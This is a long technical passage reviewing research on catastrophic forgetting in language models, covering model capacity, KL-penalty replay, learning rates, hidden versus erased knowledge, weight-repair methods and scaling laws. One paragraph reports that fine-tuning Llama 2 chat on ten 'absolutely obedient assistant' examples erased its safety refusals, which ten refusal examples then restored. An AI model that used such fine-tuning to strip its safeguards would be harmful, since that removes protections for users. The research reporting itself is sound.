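Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them, and the improvement over chance measures how much it has stored. They treat the result as a lower bound, because better training might store more. But the figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to another family of transformers, with random labels,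 and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 6 million parameters can hold 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The upper end looks realistic, because one of Morris and colleagues' models stored about 25 million bits in 6.86 million parameters. The lower end would be enough for roughly 200,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

Marek and colleagues trained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 tokens per parameter. That leaves one bit of storage for every 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Training for the lowest loss on a fixed computing budget uses far less text, around 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same model would train on 120 million tokens and have one bit for every 5 to 10 tokens.

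This arithmetic doesn't prove that the model is full at 17,000 tokens per parameter, or that it has room at 20. A model can learn once that "the" often follows "of" and use this millions of times, rather than storing its training text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in data into structure that a model with limited computing power can learn and a remainder that looks random to it. It estimates that structure makes up only a tiny fraction of the information in web text. A model fills up mostly with that structure, plus whatever it memorizes, and a token count doesn't measure either.

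*Requential Coding* (2026) offers a more direct measurement. It describes a model by encoding its training process, which uses data generated by models, so the length of the description doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It shows that neural networks are far more compressible than earlier methods had shown, and the gap grows with model size. This supports the spare-capacity view by suggesting that large networks contain much less information than their parameters could hold. The description even includes information that the model learned early in training and later lost. However, the method doesn't measure how much more a model could learn. Marek and colleagues didn't use it, and they acknowledge that they rely on proxies such as size and pretraining loss.

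### Filling up a small model

Marek and colleagues tested whether a model could learn two languages together, as McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned its two sets of sums. They trained a small transformer to convergence on mixtures of English and Spanish, varying the share of Spanish between runs. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. The model probably lacked room for both, since it saw both languages throughout and the order of training therefore can't explain the result.

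They then fine-tuned two models on Spanish, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. To discourage forgetting, they added a penalty that grows as the model's predictions on old text diverge from those it made before fine-tuning. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The more heavily trained model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two.

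The comparison is not quite fair, because the heavily trained model was also better at English to begin with and so had more to lose. Two further experiments, again in English and Spanish, address parts of this problem. In both, Marek and colleagues tried many penalty strengths and stopped each run when it reached a target loss on Spanish or had made 100 passes through the Spanish data.

One experiment kept model size at 6 million parameters and increased the amount of pretraining. Models with more pretraining forgot more. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, the models forgot less, but the heavily pretrained ones never reached the target.

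In the other experiment, they trained models of different sizes until all had the same pretraining loss. No model started out better at English, and the larger ones still forgot less. This is the most persuasive of the capacity results, but larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so they had also trained on less text. That hardly affects the capacity view, because greater size and less training both leave more room. But if long training makes models easier to damage for some other reason, the larger models may have forgotten less because they trained less.

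Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, provides some evidence for such a reason. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that rounding does more damage to models trained on more data and less damage to larger models. It suggested that longer training packs more information into the weights, which would be consistent with saturation. But Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tracked the damage during the training of several open models. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, it stayed roughly level over about ten trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end. In their own models of 160 million parameters, the damage after that final stage was about the same whether training had lasted for 10 billion tokens or 100 billion. So weights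 can become more sensitive to rounding even when the model still has room to store more information.

Fragility might explain why heavily trained models forget more under a weak penalty. It is a poorer explanation of the mixed-language result, where the small model had both languages in front of it all the time and still couldn't do well on both. (The failures to reach the Spanish target are more ambiguous, because a model that learns slowly under a strong penalty could run out of time before it runs out of room.)

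Finally, Marek and colleagues varied model size and amount of pretraining in a grid. They pretrained on educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu and fine-tuned on mathematical text until each model reached a fixed loss. They expressed forgetting as lost pretraining, so a score of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts the old text as well as if it had been pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. Without the penalty, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. The penalty mostly eliminated forgetting across the grid. Larger models still had a small advantage, but the penalty reduced forgetting far more than greater size did.

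### A penalty on changed predictions

The penalty is a form of replay, which means mixing old data, or text the model generates itself, into fine-tuning so that old predictions stay the same. Training minimizes

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay,

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, L_replay is the penalty and λ sets its strength. Marek and colleagues used λ = 10 in their experiments with mathematical text.

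To calculate the penalty, they keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning and run both models on the same piece of old text. At each position, the frozen copy gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the model in training gives it q(v). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

averaged over the text. It is zero when the two models agree on every token. If the frozen copy gives three candidates 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the penalty at that position is 0.085 nats. The weights may move as far as they like, provided the predictions on old text hardly change.

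Developers often can't get a model's pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute because it has learned to imitate the text it trained on. An ordinary image classifier can't do this because it only labels images. Marek and colleagues gave the frozen copy only a start-of-text marker, then generated text by sampling each token from the probabilities the model predicted.

Some algebra shows why this should work. If x is a text sampled from the frozen copy, the divergence over whole texts is

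D(p‖q) = E[ln p(x)] − E[ln q(x)].

The first term doesn't depend on the model in training. The second, including its minus sign, is the ordinary next-token loss on the sampled text. Training on text sampled from the frozen copy therefore pushes the model, on average, toward its old predictions. Suppose the frozen copy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 as the next word. About 70% of its samples will continue with "Paris", and a model predicts those samples best by also giving "Paris" a probability of 0.7. Real text might continue with "Paris" 95% of the time, and training on it would teach the model that new probability instead of preserving the old one.

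Comparing the full list of probabilities works somewhat better than training on the sampled tokens, because single samples are noisy.

The simplest demonstration resembles the 1989 addition experiment. Marek and colleagues taught a transformer with 2 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, then add modulo 1,000. With plain training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. When they mixed in examples the model had generated before each new task, that accuracy did not fall.

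They got a similar result with a model of 205 million parameters, which they pretrained on 30 billion tokens and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Plain fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but raised its pretraining loss. The KL penalty nearly eliminated this rise, and the penalty worked as well on text generated by the model as on real pretraining data.

Marek and colleagues ran their largest test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about a billion parameters. Although Meta had trained it to answer users, when given only the start marker it still wrote text like that used in pretraining, including the title of a medical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.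 The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they applied it to the model's own text or to the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3.

Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo 3 data, by contrast, caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model was learning a second new dataset on top of Verilog. A model's old predictions are not necessarily right on general text, which may help explain why *CapTrack* (2026), which compared legal and general-purpose fine-tuning data, found that general data did not reliably reduce forgetting.

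### Room that plain fine-tuning doesn't use

The success of replay supports this view because replay adds no weights to the model. If one setting of the same weights predicts both the old text and the new text well, the model had room for both, and something other than a lack of room caused the forgetting in plain fine-tuning.

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, had shown something similar in image networks. They trained a network on one task, then trained it further from those weights, once on a second task alone and once on both tasks together. The loss on the first task stayed low along the straight line from the original weights to the joint solution, but rose along the line to the solution trained on the second task alone. After five tasks, the jointly trained network had moved farther from its original weights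 than the one that learned the tasks in sequence, but it had forgotten less because it had avoided the directions in which the loss on earlier tasks curves sharply.

That experiment also shows that spare capacity may not be enough. When they destroyed the structure the tasks shared, they could no longer find a joint solution connected to the original weights by a straight line of low loss.

Replay is also awkward for a strong version of the separation view. If pretraining had already put old knowledge out of reach of new learning, replay would have little left to protect. In these models it had a great deal to protect. (They were mostly very small, and larger models may separate their knowledge better.)

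Replay experiments are limited evidence that large models have room to spare. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by average loss and average benchmark scores. A model's random samples will rarely mention an obscure village, and the model could lose many such facts with little effect on either average. Replay also does more than preserve old predictions, because it can change how the model learns the new material. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing general web text into fine-tuning made models of 150 million parameters better at the new task, as if they had up to 1.87 times as much new data. In Llama 3.1 8B, replay of instruction-following data raised web-navigation accuracy by up to 4.5%, and replay of general text raised accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. These gains still fit the idea of spare room, since they would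 be surprising if old and new material were competing for the last of the model's capacity.

### The learning rate

The learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, also affects forgetting at a fixed model capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters to a loss of 3.2 nats on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish, varying the learning rate in each stage. A high rate in pretraining and a low rate in fine-tuning gave the least forgetting, with or without the penalty.

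A low learning rate slows training, though. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the target and brought no further benefit, because the steps were already so small that the model followed practically the same path more slowly. Replay made it possible to use a high rate and finish much sooner without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes.

Outside these tiny models, a low learning rate does not always hold back learning of the new task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on the forgetting in a single step. The bound is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the current batch. A uniformly low rate reduced forgetting but left the model behind on the new task, so the paper recommends small steps while the loss is high and larger ones later. *Self-Preservation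 in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) found no such conflict in a test on Qwen3-1.7B. At the lowest of five rates, the model gained 12 points on a Chinese task of judging a writer's stance and kept 97% of its previously correct answers on other tasks. At the highest rate, 100 times the lowest, it lost 2 points on the new task and kept only 33% of the old answers. The researchers ran each setting only twice, and the gains at the rates in between were erratic.

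The same model, with the same capacity, can therefore keep nearly all of its old answers or lose most of them. Under the spare-capacity view, this helps to explain why a model with plenty of room may forget a lot. But it also means that the amount a model forgets in plain fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much spare capacity it has.

### Do the results carry over to larger models?

Most of Marek and colleagues' models had no more than 46 million parameters. The Llama test uses a much larger model, but it tests replay and not capacity, since it uses only one model with one pretraining history.

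Cho and colleagues, two of whom are Marek's coauthors, partly support this view with experiments on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They had a frozen copy of each model write questions and answers in the style of four benchmarks, mixed these into the fine-tuning data, and tested the model on four other benchmarks. When the 4-billion-parameter model learned a Chinese task, its average accuracy on those other benchmarks fell by 4.3 points with plain fine-tuning and rose by 1.1 points with self-generated replay. It gained about 28 points on the new task with either method. Replaying only one old task barely helped.

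In a similar experiment with 1,024 medical exam questions, the models kept 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% of their previously correct answers, from smallest to largest, when replay covered all four benchmarks. The capacity view predicts this order. But larger models may also keep more answers because they were more confident in them before fine-tuning.

These models should be a hard case for the view. The Qwen3 family was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 9,000 for the largest of the three. By this measure, the smallest is more heavily trained than Marek and colleagues' saturated model, yet it learned the medical questions while keeping most of its old answers. But the right answers to 1,024 multiple-choice questions amount to only a few thousand bits, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters can hold over a billion, so even a nearly full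 model could make room for them.

The reply is convincing, but if the model needs to store only a few thousand bits, lack of room can't be the reason that plain fine-tuning on such a small dataset does damage. Much everyday fine-tuning also uses small datasets. Saturation is probably a serious constraint mainly when a small, heavily trained model has to learn a lot, such as a whole language.

Replay also has drawbacks. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical questions with the same number of self-generated replay examples, the worst loss on another benchmark shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.2 points to 0.5. The smaller gain may be due to the model seeing fewer medical questions, so it doesn't show that the model had run out of room. Developers of larger models evidently consider replay worthwhile. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report*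 (2026) describes mixing outputs from the unmodified Nemotron 3 Super, along with some of its original training data, into the data for further training.

### Why gradient descent would use the free room

The spare-capacity view has the most difficulty explaining why ordinary fine-tuning would put new information where there is room for it. The gradient of the new loss contains no term for the old data, and *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) describes gradients as "oblivious to past knowledge". Spare capacity doesn't help much if fine-tuning changes the weights that already store old knowledge.

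One answer is that a large model has so many directions that new learning will mostly miss the old ones by chance, as in the earlier calculation with random directions. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a strong reason to doubt this in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*. In networks that learned two tasks in turn, they measured how much of the second task's weight change fell along the directions to which the first task was most sensitive. The most sensitive 0.06% of directions received nearly 10% of the change, compared with about 0.06% for a random change. Random changes of the same size did almost no harm, and they estimate that the concentration made forgetting about a thousand times worse.

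The concentration appeared even when the first task was classifying images and the second was judging the sentiment of text, so similarity between the data can't fully explain it. Peng and colleagues trace it to the trained weights. After the first task, each weight matrix passes signals strongly in only a few directions. The new task's gradients pass through the same matrices, which channel them into those few directions, and the old task depends on the same directions. They proved a version of this for simplified networks without nonlinear functions, where the effect appears in any network with more than one layer. They did not test large language models, and broad pretraining may leave more directions in use than a single image task does.

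People who hold the spare-capacity view can accept most of this. Marek and colleagues themselves treat capacity as setting a lower limit on forgetting, and the objective and learning rate determine how far a model's forgetting exceeds that limit. Replay guides training toward solutions that forget less, which the plain gradient does not do. The limit also explains why larger models kept a small advantage in the grid even with replay, when the penalty had removed most of the other causes of forgetting.

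Spare capacity doesn't explain why larger models forget less in plain fine-tuning, where nothing directs new information to the unused capacity. A larger model may need smaller corrections because it already predicts the new text better, or its gradients may spread over more directions. Its representations of old and new material may also overlap less, but then the spare-capacity view would partly depend on separation, the explanation it was meant to replace.

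## The view that fine-tuning hides knowledge more than it erases it

A model can give worse answers even when everything it knew is still in its weights. If fine-tuning mostly changes how the model responds to a prompt, then much of the forgetting measured on benchmarks is a loss of access to knowledge the model still has. The image classifier whose accuracy rose from 59.2% back to 75.9% with a new readout is a simple example of this.

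Language models can lose access in another way, because a prompt often leaves open which task it calls for. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding catastrophic forgetting in language models via implicit inference*, proposed that a model infers the task implicitly and that fine-tuning can disturb this inference. In symbols,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task),

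where the sum runs over the tasks the model can do. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it infers the right task, and none otherwise. If fine-tuning cuts the rate of right inferences from 95% to 40%, accuracy falls from about 86% to 36%, although the model is as good at the task as before.

### Steering a model back to the old task

In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to change the inferred task directly. They fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on sequences of language tasks. They then calculated a function vector for each task, which represents the task inside the model.

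To find the function vector, they gave the model prompts containing worked examples and recorded the average output of each attention head (an attention block divides its work among several heads). They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the model usually failed, and inserted the recorded outputs one head at a time. The function vector is the sum of the recorded outputs of the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer.

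When Jiang and colleagues added an old task's function vector to the activations of a fine-tuned model, its score rose by an average of 7.3 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. In another case, subtracting the new task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtraction is better evidence for hidden knowledge because that vector came from the fine-tuned model and so could not restore anything the model had lost. Both results somewhat overstate the effect, since the researchers tried five layers and reported the best.

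Some scores recovered without any intervention. Llama 2's score on a counting test fell to 67% of its original level after the second task in a sequence, then rose to 122% two tasks later. Unrelated training is unlikely to have restored the ability to count if that ability had been erased.

But one of their results fits the hypothesis poorly. Worked examples in the prompt should reduce this kind of forgetting, because they make the task easier to infer. After Llama 2 had learned a sequence of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples, and from 58.9 to 24.2, about the score from guessing, with five examples. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning distorting how the model infers a task from examples. That may be right, but the hypothesis is hard to test if it allows examples either to help or to hurt.

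### Invented people

Facts are easier to test than skills, because a model can't work out an invented person's birthday. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it how to answer but no new facts. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen.

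Within the first 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the first group of people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it at many points in training, fine-tuned each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. This retraining could restore the model's ability to answer this kind of question, but it could not supply the answers to the test questions.

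Recovered accuracy was nearly 100% throughout those first 150 steps and still 96% at the end of the stage. The recovered score is also stricter than the ordinary one, because it requires the whole answer to match rather than only the first token. Nearly all of the forgetting measured in this model was a loss of access to knowledge it still contained.

The weight changes support this reading. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering stage, which suggests these steps were undoing that stage's changes. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions. When Zheng and colleagues mixed 20% of the old questions into the final stage, accuracy on the old questions ended at 77%, compared with 11% for plain fine-tuning.

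They found a similar pattern in the safety training of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. After fine-tuning on ten examples that recast the model as an absolutely obedient assistant, its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning on ten more examples, in which the model refused harmful requests, brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence, because the score only measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, so a model that had simply learned to refuse everything would do equally well.

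Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) had already reached much the same conclusion with artificial tasks in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Fine-tuning rarely altered the model's underlying capabilities, and usually added a minimal transformation on top of them, which the researchers call a wrapper. The old capabilities returned after a few steps of training on a task that needed them.

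### Fast suppression and slow erosion

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee, Saxe and Sclocchi measured how long hidden knowledge lasts, which the findings above don't show. They used an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what the model should have learned.

The grammar expands one symbol into two, then each of those into two, until four rounds have produced a sequence of 16 tokens. Each level has 24 possible symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol can expand in six ways. These six expansions are synonyms, because they stand for the same symbol. No expansion belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a sequence to the hidden symbols that produced it.

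Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences from the smaller grammar. The new data contained no new rules, so the model only had to stop using some of the rules it had learned.

They tracked the deleted rules in several ways:

- **Generation probe.** The model generated thousands of sequences, and the researchers counted how often these used a deleted rule. The rate should be one half before fine-tuning and zero after it.
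- **Representation probe.** They took a sequence from the smaller grammar, replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym, and compared the model's final activations for the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two expansions as synonyms.
- **Prediction in context.** They put deleted rules in the earlier part of a sequence and measured how well the model predicted a last token that followed the kept rules.

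The model soon stopped generating the deleted rules, starting with those at the lowest level. The representation probe's score stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the model also predicted almost as well as possible after a context full of deleted rules, so it could still interpret rules it no longer generated. Eventually the probe score and the predictions both got worse, at about the same time.

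Luo and colleagues explain the two timescales by how the weights move. The optimizer they used, Adam, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the data keep pushing a weight the same way, the distance it has moved after t steps is about ηt. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel and the distance is only about η√t. The time needed to move a distance D is therefore

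t ≈ D/η for a steady push, and t ≈ (D/η)² for noise.

If D is 1,000 times the learning rate, a steady push takes 1,000 steps and noise takes a million.

This gives a prediction they could check by changing the learning rate. Over a tenfold range, the time until the model stopped generating deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until its representations changed was inversely proportional to its square. So the data provide a consistent training signal against using the deleted rules, but none for or against recognizing them. The ability to recognize them erodes because each batch is a slightly different random sample, and the resulting noise accumulates in the weights.

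In a second test, they removed tokens from the loss once the model gave them very low probability, which ended the pressure to suppress the deleted rules. The model's rate of generating these rules stopped falling, but the representations eroded on the same schedule as before. In a third test, they added a pull toward the pretrained weights. The model suppressed the rules just as quickly, but when the pull was strong enough, the representations lasted for the whole run.

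The two formulas may also help explain why a low learning rate reduced forgetting in Marek and colleagues' experiments. At a tenth of the learning rate, a steady push needs about ten times as many steps to move the weights the same distance. Over those steps, noise moves the weights only about a third as far (1/√10) as it does in the shorter run at the original rate.

### English without French

To test whether the same thing happens with real text, Luo and colleagues pretrained a 34-million-parameter transformer on English and French documents, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost entirely stopped writing French well before step 100. To measure its representations, they compared its activations for French sentences with its activations for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of activations became much more alike only after about 100 steps, as the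 model lost its ability to tell coherent French from scrambled French. The results were similar for English and Turkish, which share less structure than English and French do.

They also resumed training on both languages from several points in the English fine-tuning. After 100 steps of English, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it took almost as long to relearn French as a model trained only on English took to learn it.

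Each step used about 33,000 tokens, so 100 steps is 3.3 million tokens and 1,000 steps is 33 million, or only about 1% of what the model saw in pretraining. Marek and colleagues' fine-tuning on mathematical text used 10 million tokens, which is between the two. Results from a small model with a different learning rate don't establish where the limit lies for a large one, but they show that real erosion can begin within an ordinary fine-tuning run.

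The evidence from larger models is weaker. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use only one style of indentation or string formatting, the two timescales separated only in some cases. The slow timescale also depends on the new data not disturbing the old representations. Fine-tuning that gives old inputs new meanings could push those representations steadily and so change them much faster.

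### Forgetting and the change in outputs

If fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour, forgetting should follow the change in a model's outputs more closely than the change in its weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found this in *RL's Razor*, which compares ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

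Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's. Marek and colleagues' penalty uses the same quantity, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on prompts from the new task, which requires no old data.

They compared predictors in a small image network that had learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize clothing, and that they then trained further on the digits alone. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains:

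| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

One weight measure gave more importance to weights that mattered for the old task, much as the local formula for forgetting does, but reached only 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71.

The digit task also shows why two equally accurate models can forget different amounts. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. Suppose the original network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.2, and odd digits the remaining 0.2. The closest distribution that is always correct gives "4" 0.75 and "8" 0.25. Training the network to always answer "2" would be equally correct but require a much larger change. Reinforcement learning tends to stay near the closest correct distribution because it works with answers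 the model already gives. When Shenfeld and colleagues built labels from that closest distribution and used them for ordinary fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

The relationship is looser in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting (an R² of about 0.27). In one comparison, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39.3 but only 28.9 points at a divergence of 48.4. This correlation may understate the relationship because it pools tasks whose typical divergences range from single digits to more than a thousand.

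Even the stronger result supports hidden knowledge only indirectly. Benchmarks measure outputs, so it is not very surprising that a change in outputs best predicts benchmark scores. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and they list interference between representations and limited capacity as possible reasons.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

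Two studies from 2026 restored lost abilities without fine-tuning the damaged model again. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks and tested the 14 resulting models on nine benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%.

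Their repair subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and uses singular value decomposition to break each matrix of differences into simple patterns of different strengths. It discards every pattern weaker than a threshold (about 2.9 times the median strength for a square matrix) and adds the rest back to the original weights. The idea is that the strong patterns contain what the model learned and the many weak ones are mostly noise from training.

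The repair recovered an average of 80.9% of the loss across the 30 damaged scores, and the models kept 97.3% of their accuracy on the new tasks. The mathematics score returned to about 82%. However, simply blending the original and fine-tuned weights recovered 76.3%, so most of the recovery doesn't depend on finding the right patterns. The blend was worse at keeping the scores that fine-tuning had improved. Shuttleworth and colleagues, by contrast, traced forgetting to strong new directions that low-rank adaptation adds.

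These results show that much of the damage was unnecessary for learning the new task. But Abro and Tahir start from the original weights, which contain all the old knowledge, so the results aren't evidence that the damaged model still had it.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, provide better evidence on that point. They leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and attach a small side network, which takes the model's activations as input and corrects the final activations before the output embeddings. A second network generates the side network from the average shift in activations that fine-tuning caused. This second network was trained on other fine-tuned models and uses no data from the new model's specialty. The side network also determines from each prompt whether to apply a correction, so that the model can keep its new skill.

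The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their performance on the new tasks. The first figure sounds better than it is, because the models had not lost everything to begin with. The share of the loss that the repair recovered follows from the individual scores that Tang and colleagues report:

| | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Share of loss recovered |
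|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 51% |

Even these shares probably overestimate what the models had retained. The networks used for the repair learned from labelled examples of general tasks, and the repaired models beat the originals on some benchmarks. On one, Qwen scored 51.4 originally and 70.4 after repair, so recovery alone can't explain the repaired score.

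Some cases are still hard to explain without hidden knowledge. After Qwen learned to classify requests to a voice assistant, its score on a test of competition mathematics fell from 39.3% to 0%. The repair raised it to 35.8%. The side network has fewer than 10 million parameters, about 0.13% as many as Qwen, and is very unlikely to solve those problems by itself.

### What probes and relearning can show

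A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. A probe can also learn part of the task itself, so Ramasesh and colleagues also tried theirs on an untrained network. Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by training a classifier only on sequences with kept rules and then testing it on sequences with deleted rules. The classifier could succeed only if the model represented both kinds in the same way. Their test of prediction in context is more convincing because the model itself has to use the information.

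A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be gone or may have changed to a form that a simple classifier can't read.

Fast relearning is similarly ambiguous evidence. A model may recover French quickly because it still knows French, or because knowing English makes French easier to learn. Luo and colleagues found both effects. Their English-only model learned French faster than an untrained one, so the English-only model is the right baseline for judging how much French the fine-tuned model had retained.

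Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. In the grammar experiment, relearning began to take longer while the probes still showed intact representations, because continued fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable and retraining had to undo that first. The lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, whenever relearning started. (Luo and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed.)

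The best way to test whether fine-tuning has hidden facts or erased them is to retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on others, as Zheng and colleagues did. This works because learning one person's birthday doesn't help the model work out another's. The method can't show whether a skill such as mathematics was hidden or erased, because practice on some problems helps with the rest.

The 96% they recovered may not be typical, though, because they fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.000005, twelve times lower than in the bilingual experiment. If noise causes the erosion, such a low rate would delay it considerably.

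### Consequences for the other two views

If fine-tuning erases little, a high forgetting score doesn't prove that anything was overwritten, and a low score is weak evidence of how a model organizes what it stores. A larger model could score lower because it is better at inferring which task a prompt calls for, even if it keeps tasks no more separate and has no more spare capacity than a smaller model.

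This makes some of the best evidence so far harder to interpret. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places, the facts about places with name-like names may have overwritten old facts stored in similar directions. Or they may have changed how the model responds to anything that looks like a place name, leaving the old facts intact. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Jiang and colleagues compared function vectors and found more forgetting on tasks that were less similar to the new one, which a simple account based on overlap would not predict.

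Replay, too, may mainly protect access to knowledge. But lost access can't explain why Marek and colleagues' small transformer did badly on mixtures of English and Spanish, because the model had no earlier task to lose access to.

The other explanations are still needed to account for why hidden knowledge survives. In the grammar experiment, the new data had no steady effect on the old representations and contained nothing new to store. Zheng and colleagues' model had to store facts about 20,000 more people, yet it kept almost everything it had learned about the first 100,000. It needed spare capacity to do this, and its training had to put the new facts where they did little damage to the old ones.

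## Whether larger models forget less

Several studies have found that larger language models forget less, one found that they forget more, and another found no consistent trend. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measured forgetting and trained the models. Within a single model family, larger models usually lose a smaller share of their earlier abilities, but the advantage is less regular than in the cleanest experiments.

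### A formula for the rise in loss

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* provides the most systematic evidence that larger models forget less. Researchers at Apple pretrained five GPT-2-style models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. In 1,500 runs, they fine-tuned the models on twelve kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails, books and computer code, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text. Some runs also used replay, with pretraining text making up 0.1% to 5% of the mixture.

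The models went over the new text many times. Their predictions for unseen text of the same kind improved at first, then got worse as they memorized the training examples. The researchers measured forgetting at the turning point, where the model was at its best on the new kind of text. The pretraining loss at that point closely followed

L = L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E.

Here L₀ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of new text, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The researchers fitted the other five constants separately for each kind of text.

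For scientific papers from arXiv, they found α = 0.74, β = 0.30, A = 1,523, B = 544 and E = 0.06. With 30 million new tokens and no replay, the middle term for the smallest model is

1,523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 0.62 nats.

For the largest model, the rise before adding E is 0.05 nats. Adding E gives a total rise of 0.68 nats for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. A rise of 0.68 nats roughly halves the average probability of the correct token. These figures use plain counts for N and D, as the formula requires. With N and D in millions, the same constants would give a rise of about 270 nats, although a uniform guess among the models' 32,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.4.

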